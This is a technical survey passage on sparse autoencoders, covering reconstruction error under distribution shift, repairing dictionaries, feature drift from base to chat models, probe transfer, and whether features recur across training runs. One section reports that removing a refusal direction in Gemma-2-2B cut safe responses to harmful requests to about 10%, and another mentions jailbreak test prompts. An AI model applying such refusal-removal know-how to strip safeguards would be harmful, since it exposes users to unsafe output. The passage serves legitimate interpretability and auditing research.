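A held-out interval covers the expected error on further inputs from the same source, but it doesn't limit the error on inputs from other sources. Suppose an SAE has an average error of 0.2 on held-out web text, on the clipped scale from 0 to 1, and an auditor wants to apply it to chat transcripts. Every transcript contains special tokens that mark where a speaker's turn begins. If web text never contains those tokens, the SAE could have an error of 1 on all of them and its average on web text would still be 0.2.

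Any limit on the new error requires some overlap between the two distributions. If no input is more than *w* times as likely under the new distribution *Q* as under the training distribution *P*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\text{error}]\le w\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\text{error}] .$$

With an error of 0.2, this limit already reaches 1 at *w* = 5. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a related result for classifiers. They note that it does not cover most cases of practical interest, because the new distribution may contain inputs that never occurred in training. The researcher therefore has to measure the error on *Q* itself.

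### Choosing the test inputs and the baseline

The most informative test set is a random sample of the inputs the researcher will use the dictionary on, with the same prompt format and range of lengths. A researcher who doesn't yet know those inputs can test several named kinds of text, but should report each result separately, because a pooled average can hide a failure on one kind.

Results for a single dictionary can vary a lot. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B activations from educational web text and also tested a published SAE for Llama-3.1-8B.

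| Test text | Qwen: explained variance | Active features | Patched loss | Llama: explained variance | Active features | Patched loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 50 | 2.385 | 0.672 | 55 | 2.599 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 56 | 2.464 | 0.668 | 55 | 2.350 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 | 0.935 | 0.551 | 52 | 1.208 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 57 | 4.716 | 0.657 | 54 | 2.538 |

Russian text lowers the explained variance of the Qwen SAE by 0.26 but that of the Llama SAE by only 0.015. Chemistry text lowers it for both SAEs, while UN debates do not lower it much for either. A result for one dictionary on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence about any other combination of dictionary and text.

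The patched loss is lowest on chemistry, although both SAEs reconstruct chemistry worse than general text. Koriagin and colleagues describe this measure as a change in loss, but its size on general text suggests that it is the patched loss itself. Chemistry texts are probably easier to predict, with or without the SAE. To compare kinds of text, a researcher needs to subtract the original model's loss on the same text from the patched loss.

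Error on *Q* may be higher than held-out error on *P* because the dictionary is unsuitable for *Q* or because *Q* is hard to reconstruct with any dictionary. Comparison with a second SAE of the same size and sparsity, trained on *Q*, can separate these causes. Suppose an SAE trained on web text explains 75% of the variance on web text and 60% on transcripts, while one trained on transcripts explains 62% on transcripts. Then only 2 of the 15 percentage points of the drop come from using a dictionary fitted to other text.

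The difference between the average errors on *P* and *Q* needs its own confidence interval. If each average has a 97.5% confidence interval, then with 95% confidence the measured difference is off by no more than the sum of the two half-widths.

### How far the active subspace turns

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric reason for the loss of accuracy. The few directions that hold most of the activations' squared length on *P* may not hold most of it on *Q*.

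The matrix of second moments describes where the squared length lies:

$$M_P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[xx^\top],\qquad M_Q=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[xx^\top].$$

The *r* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. Let $\Pi_P$ and $\Pi_Q$ be the projectors onto the two active subspaces, meaning the matrices that map each activation to the nearest point of the subspace. For any *r*-dimensional subspace with projector Π, the projection loss on *Q* is

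$$L_Q(\Pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\|x-\Pi x\|_2^2=\operatorname{tr}\big((I-\Pi)M_Q\big).$$

$\Pi_Q$ has the lowest loss of all such subspaces, so the loss that a better choice could avoid is

$$L_Q(\Pi)-L_Q(\Pi_Q)=\operatorname{tr}\big((\Pi_Q-\Pi)M_Q\big).$$

To bound this excess, let $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $M_Q$ with eigenvectors $u_i$, and let $c_i=u_i^\top\Pi u_i$ be the share of direction *i* that the subspace covers. Then

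$$\operatorname{tr}\big((\Pi_Q-\Pi)M_Q\big)=\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i(1-c_i)-\sum_{i>r}\lambda_i c_i .$$

The first sum is what Π misses in the active directions, and the second is what it covers in the others. The shares $c_i$ add up to *r*, so the total share missing among the first *r* directions equals the total share covered among the rest. This total, *S*, also determines the distance between the subspaces, because $\|\Pi_Q-\Pi\|_F^2=2S$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

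Every eigenvalue in the first sum lies between $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_1$, and every eigenvalue in the second lies between $\lambda_n$ and $\lambda_{r+1}$. Substituting these limits gives

$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\|\Pi_Q-\Pi\|_F^2\;\le\;L_Q(\Pi)-L_Q(\Pi_Q)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_n}{2}\,\|\Pi_Q-\Pi\|_F^2 .$$

This is Lim and colleagues' Proposition 2. Their Proposition 1 limits how far the active subspace can turn. Let $\gamma_P$ be the difference between the *r*-th and (*r* + 1)-th eigenvalues of $M_P$. The left-hand inequality, with *P* and *Q* exchanged, gives

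$$\frac{\gamma_P}{2}\|\Pi_P-\Pi_Q\|_F^2\le\operatorname{tr}\big((\Pi_P-\Pi_Q)M_P\big).$$

No subspace of this size retains more of *Q*'s squared length than $\Pi_Q$, so $\operatorname{tr}((\Pi_P-\Pi_Q)M_Q)$ is at most zero. Subtracting it can only increase the right-hand side, which is therefore at most

$$\operatorname{tr}\big((\Pi_P-\Pi_Q)(M_P-M_Q)\big)\le\|\Pi_P-\Pi_Q\|_F\,\|M_P-M_Q\|_F$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by the distance leaves

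$$\|\Pi_Q-\Pi_P\|_F\le\frac{2}{\gamma_P}\,\|M_Q-M_P\|_F .$$

For example, let *n* = 2 and *r* = 1, let $M_P$ have eigenvalues 4 and 1, and let *Q* be the same distribution rotated by 30 degrees. The best line for *Q* has a projection loss of 1. The best line for *P* misses sin² 30° = 0.25 of *Q*'s main direction and covers 0.25 of the minor one, so *S* = 0.25 and the excess loss is 4 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.75. The squared distance between the projectors is 0.5. In two dimensions, both eigenvalue differences in Proposition 2 equal 3, so both sides of the inequality equal 3/2 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as the excess loss.

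Proposition 1 gives a looser limit here. The second moments differ by 2.12, so the limit on the distance is 2/3 × 2.12 = 1.41, twice the true distance of 0.71. With that limit, Proposition 2 allows an excess loss of up to 3, as much as a 90-degree rotation would cause.

The two bounds in Proposition 2 can differ greatly in a real network. The largest eigenvalue is often very large, partly because the second moment includes the squared mean, while neighbouring eigenvalues around rank 64 may be nearly equal. If $\lambda_1-\lambda_n$ is 1,000 and $\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}$ is 0.1, the same distance allows excess losses that differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Lim and colleagues describe controlling the distance as equivalent to controlling the excess loss, but the equivalence holds only up to this factor.

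The rotations they measured are large. With *r* = 64, the greatest possible distance between two subspaces is 11.3. In GPT-2 Small, at the layer where they trained SAEs, the active subspace moved a distance of 4.8 for web text collected after the model's training data, and 10.3 for both financial filings and prompts designed to elicit hallucinations.

### Why the bounds don't cover the sparse code

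A dictionary with more features than dimensions usually spans the whole space, so projecting onto that span loses nothing on any distribution. Lim and colleagues obtain a smaller subspace by taking the decoder's *r* leading singular directions, the directions that the features, taken together, align with most. An SAE can also use directions outside this subspace, and its error depends on which few features it can combine for each activation.

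For example, let *n* = 3 and let the dictionary consist of $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$, with one active feature per input. Under *P*, the activation is one of these four vectors, each equally likely. Under *Q*, it is $(\pm e_1\pm e_2)/\sqrt2$. *P* and *Q* have the same second moments, so for *r* = 2 the active subspace is unchanged and the excess projection loss is zero. But under *Q* a single feature can reconstruct only half of the squared length, so the squared error rises from 0 to 0.5.

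The bounds also assume that the dictionary's leading subspace is close to the active subspace of *P*. One measure of closeness is the average squared cosine between the two subspaces, which is 1 if they coincide and would be about 0.083 for a random 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. For the SAE trained on GPT-2, Lim and colleagues' distances give 0.26 on the training distribution and about 0.06 on the filings and the hallucination prompts. The SAE's leading subspace was therefore already far from the active one on the training distribution.

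The assumption is more reasonable for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct the output of a network component from its input. The same calculation gives 0.73 on the training distribution and 0.25 on the filings. The geometric account may therefore explain much of the damage to transcoders but less of the damage to SAEs.

### Repairing a dictionary without replacing it

If a dictionary has a high error on *Q*, a researcher can train a new one from scratch on *Q*, but this loses the features already labelled. Two methods avoid this by keeping the old dictionary.

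Lim and colleagues' Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) freezes the encoder and changes only the decoder *D*. Its first step turns the decoder's leading subspace onto the active subspace of *Q*:

$$\tilde D=U_Q\,T\,U_D^\top D .$$

The columns of $U_D$ and $U_Q$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, and *T* is the orthogonal matrix that keeps the result as close as possible to *D*. This step discards whatever the old features contained outside the *r* leading directions. The second step keeps the codes $z_i$ of *N* activations from *Q* and chooses a new decoder and offset by minimising

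$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|x_i-Dz_i-b\|_2^2+\eta_1\|(I-\Pi_Q)D\|_F^2+\eta_2\|D-\tilde D\|_F^2 .$$

This is a linear regression with penalties, so it can be solved with a formula instead of gradient training. Solving it with about 2,000 unlabelled activations took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, not counting the search for good settings.

Koriagin and colleagues instead leave the old SAE unchanged and train a second, small SAE to predict its reconstruction error $x-\hat x$ on the new text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE has 1,024 features, of which five are active on average, and they trained it on a billion tokens for each kind of text.

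| Text | Qwen: old SAE | With booster | Llama: old SAE | With booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The table gives explained variance. The gain on Russian can hardly come just from having five more active features, since five more from the old dictionary would reduce the error only a little. The patched loss of the Qwen model on Russian also fell, from 4.716 to 2.060. On general text, explained variance changed by less than 1%, because the booster's fixed thresholds keep nearly all of its features inactive there and it has no decoder offset that could shift the output even when no features are active.

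Fine-tuning the whole SAE on UN debates gave a higher explained variance on the debates than the booster did (0.850 against 0.774), but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the old SAE and training only those did nearly as well as the booster, reaching the same 0.774 on the debates with 64 active features instead of 61, and 0.716 on general text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from freezing the old features and training the new ones on suitable data, not from training on the remainder.

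Lim and colleagues compared both repairs on TopK SAEs. The next table gives the absolute change in the model's loss after patching and a comprehensiveness score. To compute the score, they remove the 32 most important features from the reconstruction and divide the resulting fall in the target token's logit by the fall from removing all features.

| Model and text | Loss change: old SAE | Booster | GAE | Comprehensiveness: old SAE | Booster | GAE |
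|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, newer web text | 0.0185 | 0.0120 | 0.0011 | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2, filings | 0.0089 | 0.0098 | 0.0037 | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2, hallucination prompts | 0.0406 | 0.0448 | 0.0017 | 1.134 | 1.243 | 1.303 |
| Pythia, newer web text | 0.0216 | 0.0211 | 0.0207 | 1.536 | 1.451 | 1.677 |
| Pythia, filings | 0.0170 | 0.0152 | 0.0098 | 1.690 | 1.598 | 1.946 |
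| Pythia, hallucination prompts | 0.0252 | 0.0166 | 0.0163 | 1.425 | 1.830 | 1.885 |

GAE has the smallest change in loss in all six rows, but its advantage is much smaller for the larger model. For an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the change on hallucination prompts only from 0.0652 to 0.0602. The boosters in this comparison were trained on 100 million tokens, a tenth as many as Koriagin and colleagues used, which may be why two of them made the GPT-2 results worse.

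Several details make the near-zero values for GPT-2 less convincing. Lim and colleagues chose the rank and the penalties separately for each kind of text, using these same two measures on other prompts from the same source, and ran everything with one seed. For the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, the change in loss was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192. The change wouldn't peak at the middle size if the method just benefited from more data.

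Comprehensiveness is also hard to interpret. Values above 1 mean that removing 32 features lowers the logit by more than removing all of them, which can happen when the remaining features work against the token. GAE increased the score even on fresh text from the training corpus, from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder, so some of its improvement elsewhere doesn't come from correcting for distribution shift.

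An experiment that applied the steps of GAE separately and together also weakens the geometric explanation. For the same transcoder on hallucination prompts, the rotation alone reduced the distance between the subspaces from 7.63 to 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The regression alone raised comprehensiveness to 0.85 and left a distance of 5.88. Together, the two steps raised it to 0.96 and left a distance of 1.59. Matching the subspaces is evidently not enough to raise comprehensiveness, although it seems to give the regression a better starting point.

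The repairs suit different purposes. GAE leaves every code unchanged, so if an auditor's deception feature was inactive before the repair, it stays inactive. GAE changes the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction, which can also change the feature's effect on the output. Lim and colleagues tracked features for nationalities, first names and professions, and found that their direct contribution to a token's logit kept its sign in 93% to 96% of cases. A booster can contain new features for what the old dictionary missed. The old labels remain valid, but someone has to find enough text to train the new features and then label them.

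### From a base model to its chat version

Researchers often have an SAE for a base model, which has learned only to continue text, but want to study the chat model made from it by further training. Both the text and the network then differ from those used to train the SAE. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two changes by measuring the unexplained variance in three settings: the base model on web text, the base model on conversations, and the chat model on conversations.

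Galichin and colleagues used six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each. Their TopK SAEs had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time, and were trained on 2 billion tokens of web text. Switching the input from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added 2% to 3%. The original SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The Qwen SAEs lost almost nothing, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

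The wording doesn't make clear whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. From a starting unexplained variance of 0.20, an 8% increase gives 0.216 if it is relative and 0.28 if it is in percentage points. The measured gap to a dedicated chat SAE may also be too small, because those SAEs were trained on only half a billion tokens.

The SAE might reconstruct the chat model's activations well only because fine-tuning hardly changes them. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and kept the tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer). On these tokens, the SAE's squared error for the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations, so the base model's dictionary describes part of what fine-tuning changed.

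It does so with different features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each activation had 100 active features, so the two codes shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new use. Some of the difference may come from TopK switching between nearly parallel features.

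Their case study on refusals is better evidence that the switch can matter. In Gemma-2-2B, they took the 64 features whose activation differed most between harmful and harmless instructions, and fitted a weighted sum of them to the direction known to control refusal in the chat model. The sum reached a cosine of 0.51 with that direction when the features were chosen from the chat model's activations, and 0.34 when they were chosen from the base model's. Only five features were in both sets.

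Removing the first reconstructed direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as much as removing the true direction did. Removing the second reduced it only to about 0.7. Adding the first direction to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the second.

A cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length outside the weighted sum, so the base dictionary covers refusal only in part. An auditor also can't assume that a feature label based on the base model's behaviour holds in the chat model, because the feature may activate in different contexts even if the dictionary reconstructs both models' activations about equally well.

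### Whether features keep their predictive meaning

In 2024, Anthropic reported that some features of an SAE trained only on text activations from its model Claude 3 Sonnet were also active on images of the same subjects. Examples like these show that a feature can keep its meaning across a shift as large as the one from text to images, but they don't show how many features do.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, or whether the input lets the model answer the question, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They used published SAEs with about 131,000 features for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They searched for single features that predict answerability at the last token, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that use the whole activation. They then applied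 the features and probes to four other datasets without retraining.

On SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. At layer 31, several features and the probe did well on equations in which a variable might be undefined. A few features matched the probe on IDK, a set of SQuAD-style questions. Features did badly on yes/no questions from BoolQ. On questions about celebrities and invented people, a few features did well but the linear probe did badly. Heindrich and colleagues describe feature transfer as ranging from almost random to better than the probes.

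Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference, so the problem isn't sensitivity to phrasing. Using groups of up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched on each dataset separately, they always found features with over 80% accuracy. They conclude that good features exist and that searching on one dataset fails to find them. But the feature that works on the celebrity questions may represent famous names, and the one that works on equations may represent undefined variables. In that case the dictionary, and perhaps the model, has no general feature for answerability, and a better search on SQuAD wouldn't find one. The linear probe's failure on the celebrity questions fits this reading, since the probe wasn't limited to the dictionary's features.

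Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in user prompts from a different distribution than the training prompts, a task closer to an auditor's needs. In an informal 2025 report, they found that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and took little compute. This result, together with parallel work, led the team to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

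According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on that report, the test prompts used new jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get around a model's refusals), and the linear probes were nearly perfect. The team had expected a probe on a few interpretable features to pick up fewer accidental correlations. But if the linear probes were nearly perfect, an SAE had almost no room to do better, so the experiment mainly shows that SAEs weren't needed for this task.

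Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes on activations of Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With ample data and no distribution shift, SAE probes had the best validation score on only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them among the methods to choose from slightly lowered average performance.

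Eight tasks also had shifted test sets of 300 examples, which differed from the training data. Two were harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests, three changed the language, and three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. On these sets, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the full activation.

Kantamneni and colleagues then examined three of the tasks on which SAE probes did badly to find out why. A language model ranked the eight selected features by relevance, based on their descriptions. For a task about mentions of a living room, the model ranked a feature for living rooms first and a feature for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living room task and by 0.052 for entailment, while the third task seemed to need all eight features.

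These gains are small. With 300 balanced examples, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026, although comparing two probes on the same examples is somewhat more precise. Irrelevant features may explain part of the failure, but a feature that accurately describes living rooms in English can also be less active in another language. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post from the same project, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks like these.

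### When a sparse predictor should transfer

The theory of Aaronson and colleagues gives a condition under which the hope behind these experiments is justified. Suppose that at most *s* of *p* features determine the label, and that a researcher considers only predictors that use at most *s* features. Let $d_s$ be the VC-dimension of such predictors once the features are fixed, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. If the number *N* of labelled examples satisfies

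$$N\ge C\,\frac{d_s+s\ln p}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

for a certain constant *C*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that fits all the training labels is wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs. This also holds on any distribution *Q* that preserves the joint distribution of the features that the predictor uses and the features that determine the label. All other features may change arbitrarily.

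The proof uses the fact that whether the predictor is wrong depends only on those features, of which there are at most 2*s*. If their joint distribution is the same under *P* and *Q*, the probability of an error is also the same, so the bound that the ordinary single-distribution theorem gives under *P* also holds under *Q*.

Aaronson and colleagues give an example of why the condition must include the features that the predictor uses. Suppose the label equals a binary feature $x_1$, and another feature $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. A predictor that outputs 1 when exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and 0 otherwise, fits every training label. If $x_2$ is always 1 in use, the predictor is always wrong, even though $x_1$ behaves as before.

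The theorem gives SAE probes less of an advantage than it may seem, because Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for predictors that depend on a few directions of the input instead of a few coordinates. A linear probe on the full activation depends on one direction, so the condition for it to transfer is no more demanding than for an SAE probe, as long as a few directions also determine the label.

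Sparsity mainly affects how many labelled examples a probe needs. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's 3,584-dimensional activations has a VC-dimension of 3,585. For linear probes that use 16 of 131,072 features, the upper bound on the VC-dimension is about 1,950, and for 128 features it is about 15,600. By this measure, a probe with 16 features needs somewhat less data than a dense one, and a probe with 128 features has no guaranteed advantage.

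The experiments also violate the theorem's assumptions. In SQuAD, the answer depends on whether the passage contains certain information, whereas in the celebrity questions it depends on whether the model knows the person. The same few features are unlikely to determine both labels. When no predictor is perfect, Aaronson and colleagues bound the error on *Q* by

$$\text{opt}+\lambda+\epsilon ,$$

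where opt is the lowest error that any allowed predictor achieves on *P*, and λ is the lowest sum of errors that a single predictor achieves on *P* and *Q*. Suppose some feature were 80% accurate on both SQuAD and the new dataset, and none did better on either. Then opt would be 0.2 and λ would be 0.4, so the bound would be at least 0.6, which is worse than guessing. Even if the relevant features kept their distribution, the theorem couldn't promise that a feature found on SQuAD would transfer.

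A researcher can check part of the condition without labels by comparing how often, how strongly and in what combinations the probe's features activate on *P* and *Q*. A clear difference is a reason to collect labelled examples from *Q* before relying on the probe. Similar activation doesn't show that the probe will work, because the label may depend on features that the probe doesn't use. For example, an answerability probe trained on SQuAD is unlikely to include a feature for famous people.

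## Checking whether features reappear in other training runs

An SAE with low error may still learn different features if it is trained again. To check, a researcher trains the SAE a second time, pairs the features of the two dictionaries, and counts the pairs that are similar enough to be matches. The choices made at each step affect the result, and published figures for the share of features that recur range from 2% to more than 90%.

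### What to change between runs

A seed can control the initial weights, the order of the activations and the choice of training text. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the initial weights and gave every run the same activations in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the seed also determined the sample of text, so a mismatch between runs could have come from the weights or from the data.

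To test whether the data and the training procedure determine the features, a researcher can change the initial weights and keep everything else fixed, including the width, the sparsity and the number of steps. A feature might also depend on the particular sample of text. Separate runs that change only the text are the best way to test this, because a mismatch then has only one possible cause.

Features can seem to recur across training runs just because the runs started from the same weights. If training moves the features only slightly from their initial directions, the two sets can still be close at the end. Korznikov and colleagues tested one baseline in which the decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training. Two such SAEs with the same seed would have identical decoder directions, even though neither learned them.

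Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed to initialise every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Another group had matched features between adjacent layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the group's positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

The positions of matched features can show that two runs started from the same initial weights. Features have no natural order, so when two runs start independently, on average only one feature per dictionary has its match at the same position. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same position (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). For independent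 runs with 16,384 features, the chance that a given pair would share a position is about 1 in 16,384. The runs therefore very probably shared their initial weights, and independent runs would probably have had fewer features in common than Ghosh and colleagues report.

### How to pair the features

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching instead pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several features can share a match. If one dictionary contains two near-copies of a "Monday" feature and the other contains only one such feature, nearest-neighbour matching counts both copies as recurring. One-to-one matching counts only one of them and pairs the other with an unrelated feature.

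The choice between nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm has made little difference in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by at least one method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose also found nearly the same share of matches with each method. Nearest neighbours are much faster to compute when there are many runs, since one-to-one matching of two dictionaries with 65,536 features can take a few hours. A researcher can use nearest neighbours throughout and check one pair of runs with the Hungarian algorithm. If the dictionaries differ in size, the matching should go in both directions, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of a close neighbour.

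### What to compare

Most studies compare only decoder directions, but two features with the same decoder direction can have different encoder directions. Paulo and Belrose therefore compute one pairing from the decoders and another from the encoders. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

Agreement between the two pairings is weak evidence without the cosine condition. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared each smaller training sample with the SAE trained on 500 million activations:

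| Training activations | Both pairings agree | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

In one of their example pairs, from a ReLU SAE, both pairings agree but the average cosine similarity is below 0.2. One feature is active on the word "average" and on statistical expressions, and its partner is active on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

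Some studies, such as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), ignore the sign of the cosine. This can count a feature and its opposite as a match, although the two are active on different inputs. Using the signed cosine avoids this problem.

The same work excludes features whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. Most of these features collapsed during training. Dead features, which are never active, cause a similar problem because they may stay close to their random starting directions and so have no match in an independent run. A low share of matches can therefore result from many dead features rather than from differences between the active ones. Reporting the share with and without dead features distinguishes the two explanations.

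A more direct test is to run both SAEs on the same held-out inputs and correlate how strongly the paired features activate. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses this test because features with similar decoder directions may be active at different times. It pairs each of 1,280 features with the one in the other SAE whose activity over time correlates best, among those with a decoder cosine above 0.7. The best of several candidates will correlate fairly well even if none is related to the feature, so the random baseline also picks the best of the same number of randomly drawn candidates.

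### The similarity that chance produces

Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so about half of each feature's squared length lies outside the direction of the other. The choice of 0.7 as a threshold is arbitrary. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, fewer features counted as recurring in every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Plotting the share of features that match against the threshold is more informative than reporting the share at a single threshold.

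A similarity score also needs a null, the score that unrelated dictionaries would get. For two random directions, whose cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, the chance that it exceeds *t* is at most about $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among *p* random features, the expected number with a cosine above *t* to a given direction is then about $p\,e^{-nt^2/2}$. The best cosine lies near the value of *t* at which this number is 1:

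$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}} .$$

For *p* = 16,384 and *n* = 768, the formula gives 0.16, slightly higher than the average of about 0.14 from a more exact calculation. For 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 0.08.

The random baseline matters most for average similarities, because an average of 0.16 would mean no agreement beyond chance in the first of these cases. It hardly affects the share of features above 0.7, because the probability that two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine that high is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

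Random directions in the full space are too weak a baseline for judging whether features reappear, because learned features are not spread evenly over all dimensions. If 16,384 random features all lay in the same subspace of about two dozen dimensions, a typical feature would have a neighbour with a cosine similarity near 0.7 by chance. SAEs trained on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture provide a stricter baseline.

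### How many runs to train

Two or three runs are usually enough to estimate the average similarity between dictionaries, but a claim about one feature needs more. If the auditor's deception feature has no match in eight further runs, its reappearance rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a match. Eight runs are still enough to distinguish a feature that nearly always recurs from one that hardly ever does.

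When several runs are available, researchers often compare every pair. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but these are not 36 independent measurements, because each run takes part in eight of them. Suppose the similarity of runs *a* and *b* is an overall mean plus a contribution from each run and some noise specific to the pair:

$$s_{ab}=\mu+u_a+u_b+e_{ab} .$$

If *u* has variance τ² and *e* has variance ε², the average over all pairs of *K* runs has variance

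$$\frac{4\tau^2}{K}+\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{K(K-1)} .$$

Treating the pairs as independent instead gives a variance of $2(2\tau^2+\varepsilon^2)/(K(K-1))$. When differences between runs dominate, this is too small by a factor of *K* − 1, so with nine runs the confidence interval would be almost three times too narrow. To avoid this mistake, researchers can use the jackknife, in which they recompute the average *K* times, leaving out one run each time, and derive the interval from the spread of the results.

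A reappearance rate doesn't have this problem. It compares the features of one chosen run, the anchor, with those of each of *N* other runs. Once the anchor is fixed, the other runs are independent of each other, so the number of matches for a feature is binomial. The shares calculated over all features still describe only that anchor, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their calculation with five anchors.

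### Two runs and nine runs on Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. By their strict matching rule, two runs shared 42% of their features. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a given run had no match in any of the other eight.

If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no match in any of the eight. The features must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they recur. For instance, the numbers fit a dictionary in which 35% of the features never recur and the others recur about 65% of the time. The share of features without any match fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.

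Two training runs of an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, possibly in part because the dictionary was so large. On Pythia-160M, overlap between runs fell when the SAE had more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found more than 90% overlap between GPT-2 runs, but Paulo and Belrose point out that those studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs.

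Some features without a match could still be described well. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then tried to predict from the description which texts would activate it. Features found in more runs had better scores on average. However, one feature without a match, which was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a score of 0.865. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find useful.

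The figures of 42%, 35% and 30% are the same in the preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025), and the version published at ICLR 2026. The later version uses "unpaired" instead of "orphan" for features without a match and adds a second method of scoring the descriptions.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and a billion tokens. For each feature of the anchor run, they calculated the reappearance rate

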